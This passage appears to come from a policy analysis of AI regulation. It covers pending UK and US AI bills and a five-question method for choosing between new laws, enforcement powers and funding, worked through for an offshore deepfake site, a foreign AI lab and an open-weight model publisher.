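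The bill was not yet law in early December. In October the government lost two votes in the House of Lords, over regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers, Martin reported in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026). On 24 November the House of Commons rejected Lords Amendment 108 by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Every Labour MP who voted rejected the amendment, so it was presumably not the Labour government's own AI clause. The bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

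The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. At least five concern finding or stopping a danger rather than forbidding a new kind of conduct: access to models, independent verification, incident reports, the power to halt a deployment and protection for whistleblowers. The committee also recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It recognises that developers in the United States and China, who produce most of the leading models, are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

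### Bills in Congress

The pending federal proposals in the United States differ in which of the three options they rely on:

- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train to be able to slow them or shut them down. It imposes a new duty on the developer. A developer could meet it for its own servers but hardly for weights that other people have downloaded.
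- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, introduced on 24 September by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set binding standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. This combines new rules with a new enforcer.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, would override state laws on AI *development* for three years but leave states free to regulate its deployment and use.

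Mills reported in October that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the Schatz-Warner bill. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. None of the three proposals would extend the FTC's power over foreign deception, which expires in September 2027.

### Five questions, in order

An adviser can usually find the right option by asking what would still stop the authority if everything else went well:

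1. Would a regulator with unlimited staff and perfect evidence win under existing law? If not, change the law, but only the element that is missing.
2. Does that law apply to this provider? If not, extend its territorial clause.
3. Can the authority find out what the provider is doing? If the provider can lawfully refuse to tell it, create a power to demand information. If nobody is looking, pay for staff.
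4. Can the authority make the provider lose more than it gains? If it could do so only by cutting the provider off, create a power over payment firms, app stores or internet companies.
5. Could the provider escape cheaply by reorganising itself? If so, close that route before spending more on enforcement.

If none of these obstacles remains and the provider is still breaking the law, the authority needs money. Otherwise, the first one remaining in the list is the binding constraint, because investigators can't win a case without a legal basis. If several obstacles remain, removing only one may change nothing, so the adviser should recommend removing them together or spending the money on reducing another harm.

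The order also puts the quickest questions first. A lawyer can answer the first two in a few weeks, while the last two may take a test case. The adviser should write down in advance what result after two years would count as failure, because ministers rarely admit unprompted that they passed the wrong law.

### A deepfake app with no assets

Suppose a site registered in the Seychelles sells fake nudes to Europeans for €1 million a year and owns nothing in Europe. The new EU ban forbids the service and applies to the site. Anyone can confirm what the site does by buying a subscription. The obstacle is the fourth question, because a €70,000 fine that nobody can collect won't close a business earning €1 million, even if the fine is certain to be imposed.

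That constraint is removed if an authority has the power to cut off payments and access to a site quickly and to extend the order to copies of the site. The EU already has part of this power in its market surveillance rules. Britain has a slower version that requires going to court. The authority still needs some investigators, but hiring them without giving them this power would mostly lead to more unpaid fines.

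Supporters of the ban can reply that a formal power is unnecessary. Apple, Google and the card companies don't want to serve an illegal business, so they may drop these apps as soon as the law is clear. San Francisco's experience gives them some support, although it took a lawsuit as well as a law. Its city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024 under existing California law, and within a year ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in the state.

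The measures of success should be total visits to nudification sites and the number of reports from victims. If an authority has blocked dozens of sites after two years and neither figure has fallen much, users have moved to copies of those sites or to software on their own computers. The money would then do more good if it were spent on prosecuting users and helping victims get pictures removed. If most of the sites lost their payment services and app store listings before any authority issued an order, the ban was enough and creating the new power wasted legislative time.

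### A foreign laboratory with large local revenue

An American laboratory that earns billions of euros in Europe presents almost the opposite problem. It has local customers, bank accounts and a brand to protect. EU law already covers its released models, and the AI Office can demand documents and access. But the Office has too few people to read the answers, test the models and defend its decisions in court.

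Enforcement money is therefore the best option in the EU. Suppose the laboratory has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, which makes the maximum fine €600 million, and saves €50 million a year by neglecting its safety duties. If the Office would collect 90% of the fine, the laboratory's expected loss is €27 million at a 5% chance of a successful case and €108 million at a 20% chance. Raising the chance to 20% is enough to make compliance cheaper for the laboratory, but no number of investigators would make it cheaper for the Seychelles site.

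The serious objection to hiring more enforcement staff is the research exemption. If the worst accidents happen during internal testing and the Act doesn't cover such testing, the extra staff will spend years investigating lawful conduct, and only an amendment could fix that. The Commission can hire staff now to oversee released models, which the Act clearly covers, and propose an amendment if its first investigations are blocked by the exemption.

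The amendment should have come first if, by the end of 2028, a court has ruled that the Act doesn't apply to testing, or the laboratories have answered fully and revealed dangerous practices but no breach. If the Office has doubled its staff by then and is still waiting for documents it requested in 2026, the problem was its reluctance to impose fines rather than a shortage of staff.

Britain needs legislation to govern the same laboratory. Its data protection and consumer laws are in force, but no general statute requires the laboratory to test a dangerous model or let the government examine it. A bigger budget for the AI Security Institute would buy better tests, but only of the models that companies choose to share. The adviser should recommend a power to demand access together with a narrow safety duty, because the government could do little about alarming test results without the power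 to act on them. Laboratories might cooperate less freely with an inspector than with a research partner. The critics of compulsion will have been right if, after two years, the institute sees fewer models before release than it did in 2026, or sees them later.

### A publisher of open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it called the world's largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Suppose the publisher of a similar model has no office, customers or income in the regulator's country.

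The third question is unusually easy to answer here. Because anyone can download the model, an authority doesn't need permission to examine it, only engineers and computers. A power to demand access therefore adds little beyond the publisher's training records. The fourth question is the obstacle, because the publisher has nothing to lose locally and can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

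The authority can still regulate the local companies that host the model or build on it, which covers much of the use of the largest models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes, roughly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes, so most people will use it through somebody else's servers. The best option is an enforcement power over those hosts and over essential services, similar to Britain's proposed power over suppliers, with enough money to test the models first. This power will become less useful as smaller models catch up with the largest ones, and it does little about a host in a third country.

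Many people who worry about open weights would choose a prohibition instead. They argue that the law has to require testing before release because publication is irreversible, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts weak safeguards for irreversible releases among its ten gaps. They are right that testing has to come before release, but a country can impose that duty only on publishers at home and on foreign ones that also want to sell a hosted service there. A publisher with no local business can ignore the duty, and only its own government can compel it to comply. The committee seems to recognise this, because it is also gathering evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it hopes Britain will secure during its 2027 G20 presidency.

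If investigators trace most serious incidents over the next two years to people running models privately or through foreign hosts, the power over local hosts will have been aimed at the wrong place, and the effort should have gone into an international agreement and stronger defences. Supporters of a prohibition will have been right if publishers with no local business start testing models before release because a foreign law requires it.
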